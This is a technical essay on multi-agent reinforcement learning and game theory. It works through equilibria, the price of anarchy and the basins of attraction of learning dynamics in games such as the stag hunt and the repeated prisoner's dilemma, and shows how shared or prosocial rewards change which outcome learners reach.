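Ten agents each decide whether to contribute to a project. If at least five contribute, all ten receive 3. Contributing costs 1, whether or not the project succeeds. The Schelling diagram for this threshold game fits into a small table:

| Co-players who contribute | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for contributing | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for not contributing | 0 | 0 | 3 |

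Contributing raises an agent's reward only when exactly four co-players contribute, because its contribution then completes the project. If exactly five agents contribute, a contributor's reward would drop from 2 to 0 if it stopped, and a non-contributor's would drop from 3 to 2 if it joined in. This is an equilibrium, and there are 252 ways to choose the five agents out of ten. Having nobody contribute is also an equilibrium, because an agent's reward would drop from 0 to −1 if it started. There are no other equilibria unless agents randomise. With one to four contributors the project fails anyway, and with six or more it would succeed without any one of them, so each contributor would gain 1 by stopping.

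Welfare is 30 − 5 = 25, the highest possible, in each of the 252 equilibria. It is 0 in the one other equilibrium, where nobody contributes. A game with separate rewards can therefore have hundreds of equilibria of which only one is sub-optimal.

This game has both greed and fear, as Hughes and colleagues define them. However many players contribute, those who don't receive 1 more than those who do. Defectors also receive more than cooperators in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the best outcome is unstable, but in this game the best outcome is stable in 252 versions.

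The game has more sub-optimal equilibria if agents can randomise. Suppose four agents always contribute and the other six each contribute with probability 0.197. Each of the six then expects a payoff of 2 whether it contributes or not. Each of the four has about a 39% chance that its contribution decides the result, which is worth more than the cost of 1, so it has no reason to stop. Welfare averages only 16.8, because the project fails more than a quarter of the time. There are 210 ways to choose the four, so randomising adds at least 210 sub-optimal equilibria. "Many" is therefore right for this game only if randomised equilibria count.

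Suppose the designer gives every agent the sum of all ten rewards. If exactly five agents contribute, the shared reward is 25. It drops to −4 if one of them stops and to 24 if another agent joins. If nobody contributes, the shared reward is 0, and it drops to −1 if one agent starts. All 253 equilibria therefore remain, including the one in which nobody contributes, and the same reasoning as before rules out every other number of contributors. Randomised equilibria in which four agents always contribute also remain, but the other six now each contribute about half the time, and welfare averages 22.5.

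Sharing the reward does remove the disagreement over who should contribute. With separate rewards, an agent receives 2 in the 126 efficient equilibria where it contributes and 3 in the 126 where it doesn't, so each agent prefers the equilibria where it doesn't contribute. With the summed reward, every agent receives 25 in all 252 and has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Sub-optimal equilibria in team games

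As Du and colleagues note, the best outcome of a team game is always an equilibrium. No agent can raise a shared reward that is already at its maximum. Other equilibria can be worse, because an outcome is an equilibrium whenever no agent can improve it by changing its policy alone, even if two agents could improve it by changing theirs together.

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, which they introduced in 1998, is the standard example. Two agents choose one of three actions each, and both receive the number in the table:

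| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, and the best outcome for both is that both choose A. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since any change by a single agent lowers the reward from 7 to 6, 0 or −30. To get from 7 to 11, the agents have to switch to A together. If only one of them does, both lose 37.

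Agents that choose separately can fail to coordinate even when the equilibria are equally good. Garrido-Merchán points out that a team game is a single-agent problem for a central planner who picks everyone's actions, but not for independent learners, because they also have to pick the same optimum. In the threshold game, a planner can choose any five agents to contribute. If ten agents each toss a coin to decide instead, exactly five contribute only about a quarter of the time.

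In tables of random numbers, team games have more equilibria in which neither agent randomises, on average, than games with separate rewards. Consider two agents with ten actions each. If their rewards are independent, a cell is an equilibrium when the row agent's reward is the highest of the ten in its column and the column agent's is the highest of the ten in its row. Each of the 100 cells has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting both conditions, so the average number of these equilibria is 1. In a team game, the shared reward must be the highest of the 19 in its row and column, so the average is 100/19, or about 5.3. In a zero-sum game, the row agent's reward must be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, and only about one table in 9,200 has such a cell.

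The gap widens with more agents. Games with ten agents and two actions each still average one equilibrium if the agents' rewards are independent, but they average 1,024/11, or about 93, if the agents share a reward. Barring ties, only one of the 93 is the best outcome. In *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, Rinott and Scarsini (2000) studied games where the agents' rewards are positively or negatively related, and showed that the relation changes how the number of equilibria is distributed as games grow large.

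Real environments differ from random tables, and sharing the reward can reduce the number of sub-optimal equilibria in a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the summed rewards are 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Either agent can now increase its reward by switching from mutual defection to cooperation, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the sums are 8 if both agents hunt stag, 3 if only one does and 4 if neither does, so both equilibria remain. Still, the random tables are enough to reject a general rule that separate rewards create more sub-optimal equilibria. Du and colleagues' warning is better founded if it refers to two problems that cannot occur in a team game. With separate rewards, an agent may gain by leaving the best outcome for the group, and agents may rank the equilibria differently.

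### Repeated games and the folk theorem

If the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, each can make its next action depend on what the other did before. Suppose both cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. Two agents that keep cooperating each earn 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. An agent that defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

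3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ,

which means γ ≥ 0.5. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Leibo and colleagues use a milder prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, for which it is only one-third.

Tit-for-tat punishes less. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous action. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted rewards for three policies are as follows, with the row agent's first:

| | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat |
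|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10, 10 | 50, 0 | 14, 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

The first two rows and columns alone form a prisoner's dilemma, so a designer who tested only those two policies would conclude that cooperation is unstable. Adding tit-for-tat makes cooperation stable, because an agent that faces tit-for-tat earns 30 by cooperating and 14 by always defecting. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 26.3 at γ = 0.9. It would earn more than cooperating if γ were below two-thirds, so agents must be more patient to sustain cooperation under tit-for-tat than under permanent punishment.

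Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to tit-for-tat against a constant defector drops from 10 to 9. The payoffs for defection and tit-for-tat are R = 30, T = 14, P = 10 and S = 9, which makes the choice between them a stag hunt. Repetition therefore makes the group's best outcome an equilibrium, but agents can still settle on the worse one.

Repeated games can have far more than two equilibria. The folk theorem states, roughly, that if agents are patient enough, any combination of average rewards the game can produce is possible at an equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure against the worst its co-players can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can secure 1 per round by defecting. Suppose two agents both cooperate in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth the first defects while the second cooperates. They average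 3.5 and 2.25. The second agent gets less, but permanent punishment for deviating would leave it with 1 per round, so with enough patience the arrangement is an equilibrium.

Welfare at an equilibrium can be anything from 2 to 6 per round, and infinitely many equilibria are sub-optimal, which is more than the survey's "many" suggests. If both agents receive the sum of their rewards instead, either agent can guarantee at least 5 per round by cooperating, so no equilibrium averages less than 5. Infinitely many sub-optimal equilibria remain, but the group loses far less in them.

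The theorem's conditions are easy to violate in practice. Agents need memory, or at least observations that reveal what a co-player did earlier, because a policy can't punish defection it can't detect. The end of the game also has to be uncertain. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so threatening to defect then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Finally, the threshold applies to γ per round of interaction, not per time step. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If a chance to cooperate came up only once every 100 steps, the factor per round would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is too low for permanent punishment to sustain cooperation in the game above.

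### Agents that settle on different cooperative outcomes

In a game with many good equilibria, agents can cooperate in incompatible ways. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this in bargaining problems. These are games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently, where Pareto-optimal means that no other outcome helps one agent without hurting another. Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents want to attend the same concert:

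| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither agent can gain by failing to match, so this isn't a social dilemma. But different ideas of a good outcome favour different concerts. Bach has the higher total reward (5 instead of 4), and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off agent (2 instead of 1). Choosing the concert by a coin toss that both agents can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest product of average rewards.

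The problem appears when separate companies train their agents independently and the agents meet only afterwards. Researchers measure it by comparing self-play, where both agents come from the same training run, with cross-play, where they come from different runs. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, tried two algorithms on the repeated version of the game, with 40 training runs each. In LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, each agent allows for the effect of its own policy on what its co-player learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative policy for a chosen measure of welfare, and punishes a co-player that it catches deviating. The average rewards per round were:

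| Pair of agents | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents from different runs earned about half the welfare of agents from the same run. This is about what they would earn at the game's randomised equilibrium, where the agents average 1.33 and 0.67, though this may be a coincidence. The tit-for-tat agents cooperated well across runs if their designers had picked the same measure of welfare, and earned nothing otherwise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty. A developer who tests only in self-play would see good results in both games.

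The 2021 paper also reports that, in a grid game with the same kind of conflict, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a co-player's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it. The researchers then let each agent accept a set of welfare measures and switch measures when it recognised that its co-player was following a different one. Agents whose sets overlapped could then cooperate.

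An agent flexible enough to accept either concert ends up at whichever one a stubborn co-player insists on. In the working draft, two flexible agents get average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Either can do better by insisting on its favourite, which gives 4 to the first agent or 2 to the second, but if both insist they get nothing. Choosing whether to be flexible therefore has the same ordering of payoffs as the game of chicken, and an algorithm alone can't settle who should give way.

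The experiments behind these results involve two agents that know each other's reward functions, which real companies may not want to disclose. The results also may not extend to bargaining problems that have a natural solution. For example, the threshold game treats all ten agents alike, so choosing the five contributors by public draw would give every agent an equal chance and an average reward of 2.5. In the version of Bach or Stravinsky above, the agents' positions differ, and even the coin toss favours the first agent.

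### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Economists and computer scientists use two ratios to measure how much welfare a group loses at equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. If the price of stability is above 1, no equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare. If the price of anarchy is above the price of stability, the group's welfare depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

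The table applies both ratios to the games discussed so far. It leaves out randomised equilibria and counts a shared reward once, not once per agent. The contribution game is the ten-agent game used earlier to measure noise, in which each contribution lowers its agent's own reward by 0.8 and raises the sum of rewards by 1.

| Game | Best welfare | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
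|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, once | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, summed reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated, γ = 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution game | 10 | 0 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Threshold game | 25 | 0 | 25 | unbounded | 1 |
| Climbing game | 11 | 7 | 11 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |

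Repeating the prisoner's dilemma lowers its price of stability from 3 to 1 but leaves its price of anarchy at 3. Sharing the reward in that game lowers both. In every team game the price of stability is 1, because the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy can be any size. For example, the threshold game's price of anarchy remains unbounded when the agents share the summed reward.

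Randomised equilibria can raise the price of anarchy. In one equilibrium of the climbing game, each agent plays A with probability 5/16 and C otherwise, for an average reward of 3.44. Including this equilibrium raises the price of anarchy from 1.57 to at least 3.2.

The ratios suit games where zero welfare has a clear meaning, such as no goods produced or no apples eaten. Reinforcement learning rewards often have no such zero. Adding 10 to every reward in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma doesn't change the agents' incentives, but it lowers both ratios from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. The prisoner's dilemma in Stastny and colleagues' working draft has no positive payoffs. Mutual cooperation has a welfare of −2 and mutual defection −4, so the price of anarchy is 0.5, as if the equilibrium were better than the optimum. In such cases, the difference in welfare is safer to report.

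Agents may never learn the worst equilibrium, so a high price of anarchy also doesn't mean that they will end up there. Agents that have stopped learning can do badly even when the price of anarchy is low. In Bach or Stravinsky, the worst equilibrium without randomising has a welfare of 4, but two agents with fixed and incompatible policies receive 0 in every round. Either would gain by switching, so their policies are not an equilibrium and don't affect the price of anarchy.

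## Predicting which equilibrium the learners will reach

Where a training run ends depends on the agents' starting policies and how the learning rule changes them, so a designer can't predict it from the game's equilibria and their welfare alone. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning ends there. In a two-by-two game, a few lines of algebra give the basins exactly.

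### Gradient ascent in the stag hunt

Suppose agent 1 hunts stag with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂. As before, stag earns agent 1 an average of 4p₂ and hare earns it 2 + p₂, so its expected reward is

4p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(2 + p₂).

The slope of this reward in p₁, with p₂ held fixed, is 3p₂ − 2. Gradient ascent therefore raises p₁ when p₂ is above the threshold of 2/3 and lowers it when p₂ is below. Agent 2 follows the same rule with the roles swapped.

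Untrained agents often choose each action about half the time. The table shows two such agents changing their probabilities by a tenth of the slope at each step.

| Step | Probability of stag | Slope | Expected reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.65 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.85 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −1.43 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −1.86 | 1.96 |
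| 6 | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

Each change would raise the agent's own reward if its co-player's policy stayed the same. But when an agent hunts hare more often, it lowers the co-player's reward and makes stag a worse choice for the co-player, so the slope toward hare gets steeper for both. The agents finish with a reward of 2 each, less than the 2.25 they earned by choosing at random.

If one agent starts above 2/3 and the other below, the first becomes less likely to hunt stag and the second more likely. Adding the two slopes shows that p₁ + p₂ changes at the rate 3(p₁ + p₂) − 4, so the sum grows if it starts above 4/3 and shrinks if it starts below, while the gap between the agents closes. The basin of the stag equilibrium is therefore the set of starts with p₁ + p₂ above 4/3. In the unit square of possible starts, this set is a triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of (2/3)²/2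 = 2/9. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly, about 22% of runs reach the stag equilibrium. Agents that start near one-half almost never reach it, because their probabilities sum to about 1, well below 4/3.

The 22% figure applies to agents that take small steps, learn at equal rates and adjust their probabilities directly. Neural networks usually adjust a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. This slows learning when a probability is close to 0 or 1, which raises the share to about 30% in this game. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% of the starts on a 21 × 21 grid. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026), where each hunter chooses how much to commit to the stag,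 plain gradient learning reached stag from 36 of 81 starts and hare from the other 45. These figures can differ because the share depends on the payoffs and on how the policy is represented.

### Risk dominance

The threshold of 2/3 depends on all four payoffs, including the two that agents never receive at either equilibrium. Suppose hunting stag alone paid 1.5 instead of 0. Both equilibria would remain, with the same welfare and price of anarchy, so a designer who compared only the equilibria would see no change. But the threshold would fall to 1/3, and the stag basin would grow from 22% to 78% of starts.

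In a symmetric two-by-two game with two such equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a co-player that picks each action half the time. Against that co-player, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant even though both agents earn more when both choose stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction. The share of starts that lead to stag is 2(1 − p*)² if the threshold p* is above one-half and 1 − 2p*² if it is below.

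Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain the slide towards hare in terms of beliefs. An agent with a little too much doubt about its partner chooses the safe action. The partner sees this and becomes less likely to hunt stag, which confirms the doubt. (One of their footnotes gets the condition backwards, calling hunting stag risk-dominant when the threshold is above one-half.)

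Du and colleagues claim that training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to lead to a good outcome. This is therefore true of stag hunts in which hare is risk-dominant, but not of a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/3, where two untrained agents would normally learn to hunt stag.

### What a shared reward changes

With the summed rewards given earlier (8 for two stag hunters, 3 for one and 4 for none), the slope in p₁ becomes 6p₂ − 1, so the threshold falls to 1/6. By the same argument as before, learning reaches stag whenever p₁ + p₂ is above 1/3. Starts below that line form a triangle of area (1/3)²/2 = 1/18, so about 94% of starts lead to stag, including the one at one-half.

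The threshold falls because the summed reward includes the effect of an agent's choice on its co-player. Hunting stag helps the co-player whatever the co-player does, so an agent that ignores this effect underrates stag. Sharing the reward leaves both equilibria in place, as the previous section showed, but it reduces the share of starts that lead to the poor one from 78% to 6%. For this game, the second half of the survey's claim is wrong about the number of equilibria but is a good guide to training.

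The climbing game shows that a shared reward can also lead learners to a poor equilibrium. Against a co-player that chooses A, B and C equally often, A earns −6.3 on average, B −5.7 and C 1.7, so both agents shift towards C. Once A is rare, B is the better reply to C because it earns 6 instead of 5. Both agents then shift again and settle on B, where they earn 7. They would earn 11 if both chose A, but they abandoned it early because of the losses from failed attempts to coordinate on it.

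Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what a designer can do with control over only one of the agents. They define a prosocial agent as one trained on

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its co-player's reward,

and prove that in stag hunts the basin of the good equilibrium grows as α increases for either agent. In the stag hunt above, an agent's threshold is 2/3 − α. If just one agent gives both rewards equal weight (α = 0.5), learning reaches stag when p₁ + p₂ is above 5/6, which covers 65% of starts. That includes two agents that start at one-half. At α = 2/3 the threshold reaches zero, so the prosocial agent always learns to hunt stag and its selfish co-player follows.

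Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations support this. Pairs of selfish policy-gradient agents did badly in a stag hunt when the penalty for hunting alone was large enough, and making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent benefits too, because its own long-run reward is higher at the stag equilibrium. The same kind of improvement appeared in several grid games and an Atari game.

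The result doesn't carry over reliably to larger groups. In one game, five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, lose some reward for that effort, and receive a common return that depends on the lowest effort. An agent that works harder than the co-player with the lowest effort raises nobody's reward, so concern for the others gives it no reason to do so. Making even many of the agents prosocial sometimes didn't help in this game, or in a stag hunt where all five agents were connected to one another. In a star network, where four agents each play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial had a large effect.

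### Searching with random rewards

A designer who can retrain from new starting policies might hope that one run eventually lands in the good basin. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, examine how long that could take. Let ε be the amount an agent loses by leaving the stag equilibrium, divided by the amount it loses by leaving the hare equilibrium. They prove that, from uniformly random starts and with ε below 1, policy gradient finds stag with probability at most

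(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

For the stag hunt above, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 5/9, while the exact probability is 22%. The bound is loose because it excludes only starts where both agents are below the threshold. The exact probability is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², which shrinks with the square of ε. If mutual stag pays 4, hunting hare beside a stag hunter pays 3, mutual hare pays 1 and hunting stag alone pays −100, the bound is about 2%, but only about one start in 5,200 leads to stag. Tang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on this game and on versions with milder penalties of 5, 20 and 50, using ten random seeds for each. The agents rarely reached stag, and reached it less often as the penalty grew.

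Their alternative is to randomise the rewards. They train agents on many copies of the game with different payoffs, test all the resulting policies in the original game, and continue training the best ones there. This works because stag is an equilibrium of the original game, so agents that learned it in another copy have no incentive to switch. They prove that, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, training on N copies finds stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, whatever ε is. The constant 0.6 looks slightly too low. A quarter of such games lead to an outcome where only one agent hunts stag, and by symmetry the rest divide equally between stag and hare, so each copy leads to stag with probability 3/8 and the constant should be 0.625. With that correction, training on ten copies still finds stag about 99% of the time.

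Tang and colleagues also tried the method in games with many steps. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can eat apples worth 2 or catch a monster together for 5 each, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. Randomising the rewards consistently led to joint hunting and earned much more than ordinary policy gradient, several exploration methods, or sharing the reward between the two agents. The 94% calculated for the matrix game therefore may not hold in a longer game, where agents must reach the same square at the same moment to hunt together.

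Tang and colleagues also used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Agents trained in the original game sometimes hunted together at first. Then one would eat its partner by accident, receive a large reward and learn to attack, after which both kept apart. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, agents trained with the full method earned 8.9 each, compared with 3.3 for the best of several ordinary runs trained in parallel. Part of that gain came from agents taking turns to let each other eat some of their mass, which increased their rewards because losing mass carried no penalty. Among the altered games, the best results before further training came from one that kept rewards individual but gave none for eating the other player. Its agents earned 6.0, compared with 5.1 and 4.8 in two altered games with shared rewards, though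 they ran only three seeds.

### Noise that moves learners between basins

The basin where learning starts determines the outcome only if learning is smooth. Agents that keep making random choices can move from one basin to another, so the starting point matters less in a long run. Garrido-Merchán calculates this effect for log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action and the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its payoff. His stag hunt has slightly different payoffs from the version above, but the gain from switching is the same in every cell, so the results apply to both. With a lot of noise, the agents spend 26% of their time at the stag equilibrium and 43% at the hare equilibrium. As the noise shrinks, these shares change to 12% and 85%, and eventually to almost 0% and almost 100%.

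He concludes that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and that more data or a larger network won't change this. With the summed reward, the same calculation puts the learners at stag 77% of the time at the highest noise level and over 99.9% at the middle one. In any team game, log-linear learning with very little noise spends nearly all its time at the best outcome, but it may take extremely long to get there. In the climbing game, for example, the agents can move from B to A only through a joint action that gives a reward of 0 or less.

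Garrido-Merchán's conclusion is too broad, because other kinds of noise can select a different equilibrium. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study Q-learning from batches of experience, where the noise comes from the limited number of samples. They estimate how often learners switch between the two equilibria of a stag hunt when exploration is rare. For the game above, with batch size B and learning rate η, their formulas give a rate of leaving stag that scales as exp(−B/η) and a rate of leaving hare that scales as exp(−B/4η). Q-learners would therefore spend most of their time hunting stag, even though hare is risk-dominant. They leave hare more often because a learner that explores stag sometimes meets another explorer, so its estimate of stag's value fluctuates widely and occasionally exceeds its estimate of hare's.

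This analysis covers self-play in which both players have the same estimates and so switch to stag together. If they had separate estimates, the first player to switch would usually hunt stag alone. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, smaller batches led to faster escapes from mutual defection, as the formulas predict, but the game was a stag hunt in which cooperation was already risk-dominant.

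### Why reciprocity is hard to find from a random start

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can benefit an agent only if it affects what the co-player does later. If the co-player chooses at random and ignores the agent's actions, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 2 when the co-player cooperates and by 1 when it defects, or 1.5 on average. No later gain offsets this loss, whatever the discount factor, so an agent trained on its own reward learns to defect.

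Now let the co-player's next action depend on the agent's last one. Suppose it is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by an amount Δ, while still cooperating half the time overall. If the agent chooses at random in the next round, the co-player's cooperation is then worth 3.5 to it on average, 3 if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects. Cooperating now pays if

3.5 γ Δ > 1.5.

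At γ = 0.9, this requires Δ to be at least 0.48, so the co-player has to be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. Below γ = 0.43, even a co-player that copies the agent every time is not responsive enough.

At the start of training, Δ is close to zero for both agents. An agent has no incentive to become more responsive, because reciprocity only increases its reward if the co-player changes its behaviour in response. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Once defection is nearly universal, the required Δ falls to about 28 points, but a co-player that always defects has a Δ of zero. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ordinary policy gradient likewise stayed close to the lowest possible level of cooperation in this game.

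Agents that choose between complete policies are much more likely to reach cooperation. If the co-player uses tit-for-tat with probability x and otherwise always defects, then with the discounted rewards given earlier for γ = 0.9, an agent earns 30x + 9(1 − x) from tit-for-tat and 14x + 10(1 − x) from constant defection. Tit-for-tat is better once x is above 1/17, or about 6%. In this two-policy game, gradient ascent on the probability of using tit-for-tat would lead to the cooperative equilibrium, which is stable, from more than 99% of starting points. In the full game, however, agents that learn one action at a time start outside that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

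Agents that choose among complete policies can learn to cooperate, as an experiment by Geng and colleagues shows. The agents had 100 strategies, each specifying how often to cooperate after the co-player cooperated and after it defected. Starting from a uniform choice, the population moved first to constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that still cooperates about a quarter of the time after a defection. The agents then cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%. The researchers supplied the reciprocal strategies, so the agents did not have to discover them.

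A single learner can also learn to cooperate if its co-player already reciprocates. Garrido-Merchán shows that a fixed tit-for-tat player turns the game into an ordinary decision problem with two states, determined by the learner's last move. Single-agent methods can then find the best reply, which is to cooperate if the learner gives enough weight to future rewards.

### Memory, discounting and exploration

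Two agents without memory can only sustain mutual defection, but one bit of memory is enough to let them punish defection permanently. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that a reported rate of cooperation reflects the network's memory and the discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. If agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the reason may be only that permanent punishment starts to work at γ = 0.5. He adds that comparing an algorithm whose network has memory with one whose network doesn't is not a fair test of the two learning rules.

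Exploration makes some reciprocal policies unsustainable. Geng and colleagues found that tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome for Q-learners that remember only the last round, although two tit-for-tat players are at an equilibrium if neither makes mistakes. Random exploration occasionally puts the players in situations they would otherwise never reach. If a tit-for-tat co-player has just defected by accident, a patient agent does better to keep cooperating than to copy the defection. Such an agent drifts towards cooperating unconditionally, which then gives its co-player an incentive to defect.

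The two cooperative policies they found stable were permanent punishment and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise, so after one agent defects alone, both defect once and then resume cooperating. In their version of the game, cooperating reduces an agent's reward by c and increases its co-player's by b. Permanent punishment requires γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, these thresholds are only 0.2 and 0.25. At γ = 0.999, Q-learners that began by always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. Permanent punishment became unstable when γ was high and exploration was rare.

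With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, win-stay, lose-shift isn't stable for any γ below 1. An agent that defects once gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), so any discounting makes the gain worth more than the loss. Geng and colleagues' learners found this policy more reliably than any other, but it is stable only if the temptation to defect is weak and the agents are patient.

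Agents can learn to cooperate only because they explore too little. Geng and colleagues studied two identical Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma without memory, where defection is always better. If the agents rarely explore, they are mostly cooperating together when they update their estimate for cooperation, and mostly defecting together when they update their estimate for defection. Cooperation then looks better because the estimates compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, this can happen when the exploration rate is below 29%, if the agents start with sufficiently optimistic estimates. With more exploration, the agents learn that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward, and cooperation disappears.

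In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) map the outcomes for agents that remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring. Depending on the discount factor and the exploration rate, the equilibria are mutual defection alone, permanent punishment alone, or both. Where both exist, the speed of policy changes affects which one the agents reach. The agents test a policy for a batch of rounds, then move part of the way towards the best reply they found. Moving more slowly does not change the equilibria, but it changes their basins of attraction, because action values that are far apart in the target policies have more influence than ones that are close together. Slower changes made cooperation more likely in some settings and defection more likely in others, so lowering the learning rate does not always improve outcomes.

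### When simple learners cooperate or collude

Q-learners often do cooperate in simulations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 1.2 for defecting on a cooperator. Agents that learned slowly and had a high discount factor cooperated at a high level. Those that learned slowly but had a low discount factor cooperated at a low level, and the rest defected. The study attributes the cooperation to win-stay, lose-shift. Under that policy, an agent that defects once gains 0.2 and then loses 1 in the next round, so a discount factor of only 0.2 is enough to sustain cooperation. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the more pessimistic calculation above, which used a much larger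 temptation to defect.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups of learners. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and let each see how many of its neighbours had cooperated. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when they happened to explore. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours, and with twelve a typical spell of cooperation lasted a single round. Even at the peak, the average agent valued defection more highly than cooperation in every situation. Ku and colleagues conclude that too much information harms cooperation, but each extra neighbour was also an extra partner in the game. With twelve partners, one agent's cooperation has less effect on what any of them sees, so reciprocity would probably be harder to learn even if the extra information did no harm.

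Pricing is the best-known case outside grids and matrices. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which Martucci and colleagues discuss, independent Q-learners that set prices in a repeated market learned to collude. This equilibrium is good for the sellers and bad for customers, but a welfare measure that adds up only the sellers' rewards would count it as a success because it leaves out the customers' losses. Researchers dispute how general the result is, and den Boer and colleagues argue that the learners need an implausibly long time to reach collusion. Barfuss and Meylahn, whom Martucci and colleagues also cite, found that the noise from learning in finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A calculation of basins of attraction that ignores this noise can therefore underestimate how often real learners cooperate.

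### What theory guarantees

The most general positive results concern regret. An agent's regret is the total reward that its best fixed action would have earned against the co-players' actual moves, minus what the agent did earn. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the co-players do. If every agent uses one, the distribution of their joint actions over the whole run approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions from which no agent can gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others continue as before. They include every Nash equilibrium, as well as distributions in which the agents' choices are correlated, as when all the agents follow a public coin toss.

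The guarantee covers average play over the run. The agents' latest policies can keep changing, and may even move away from equilibrium while the average approaches it.

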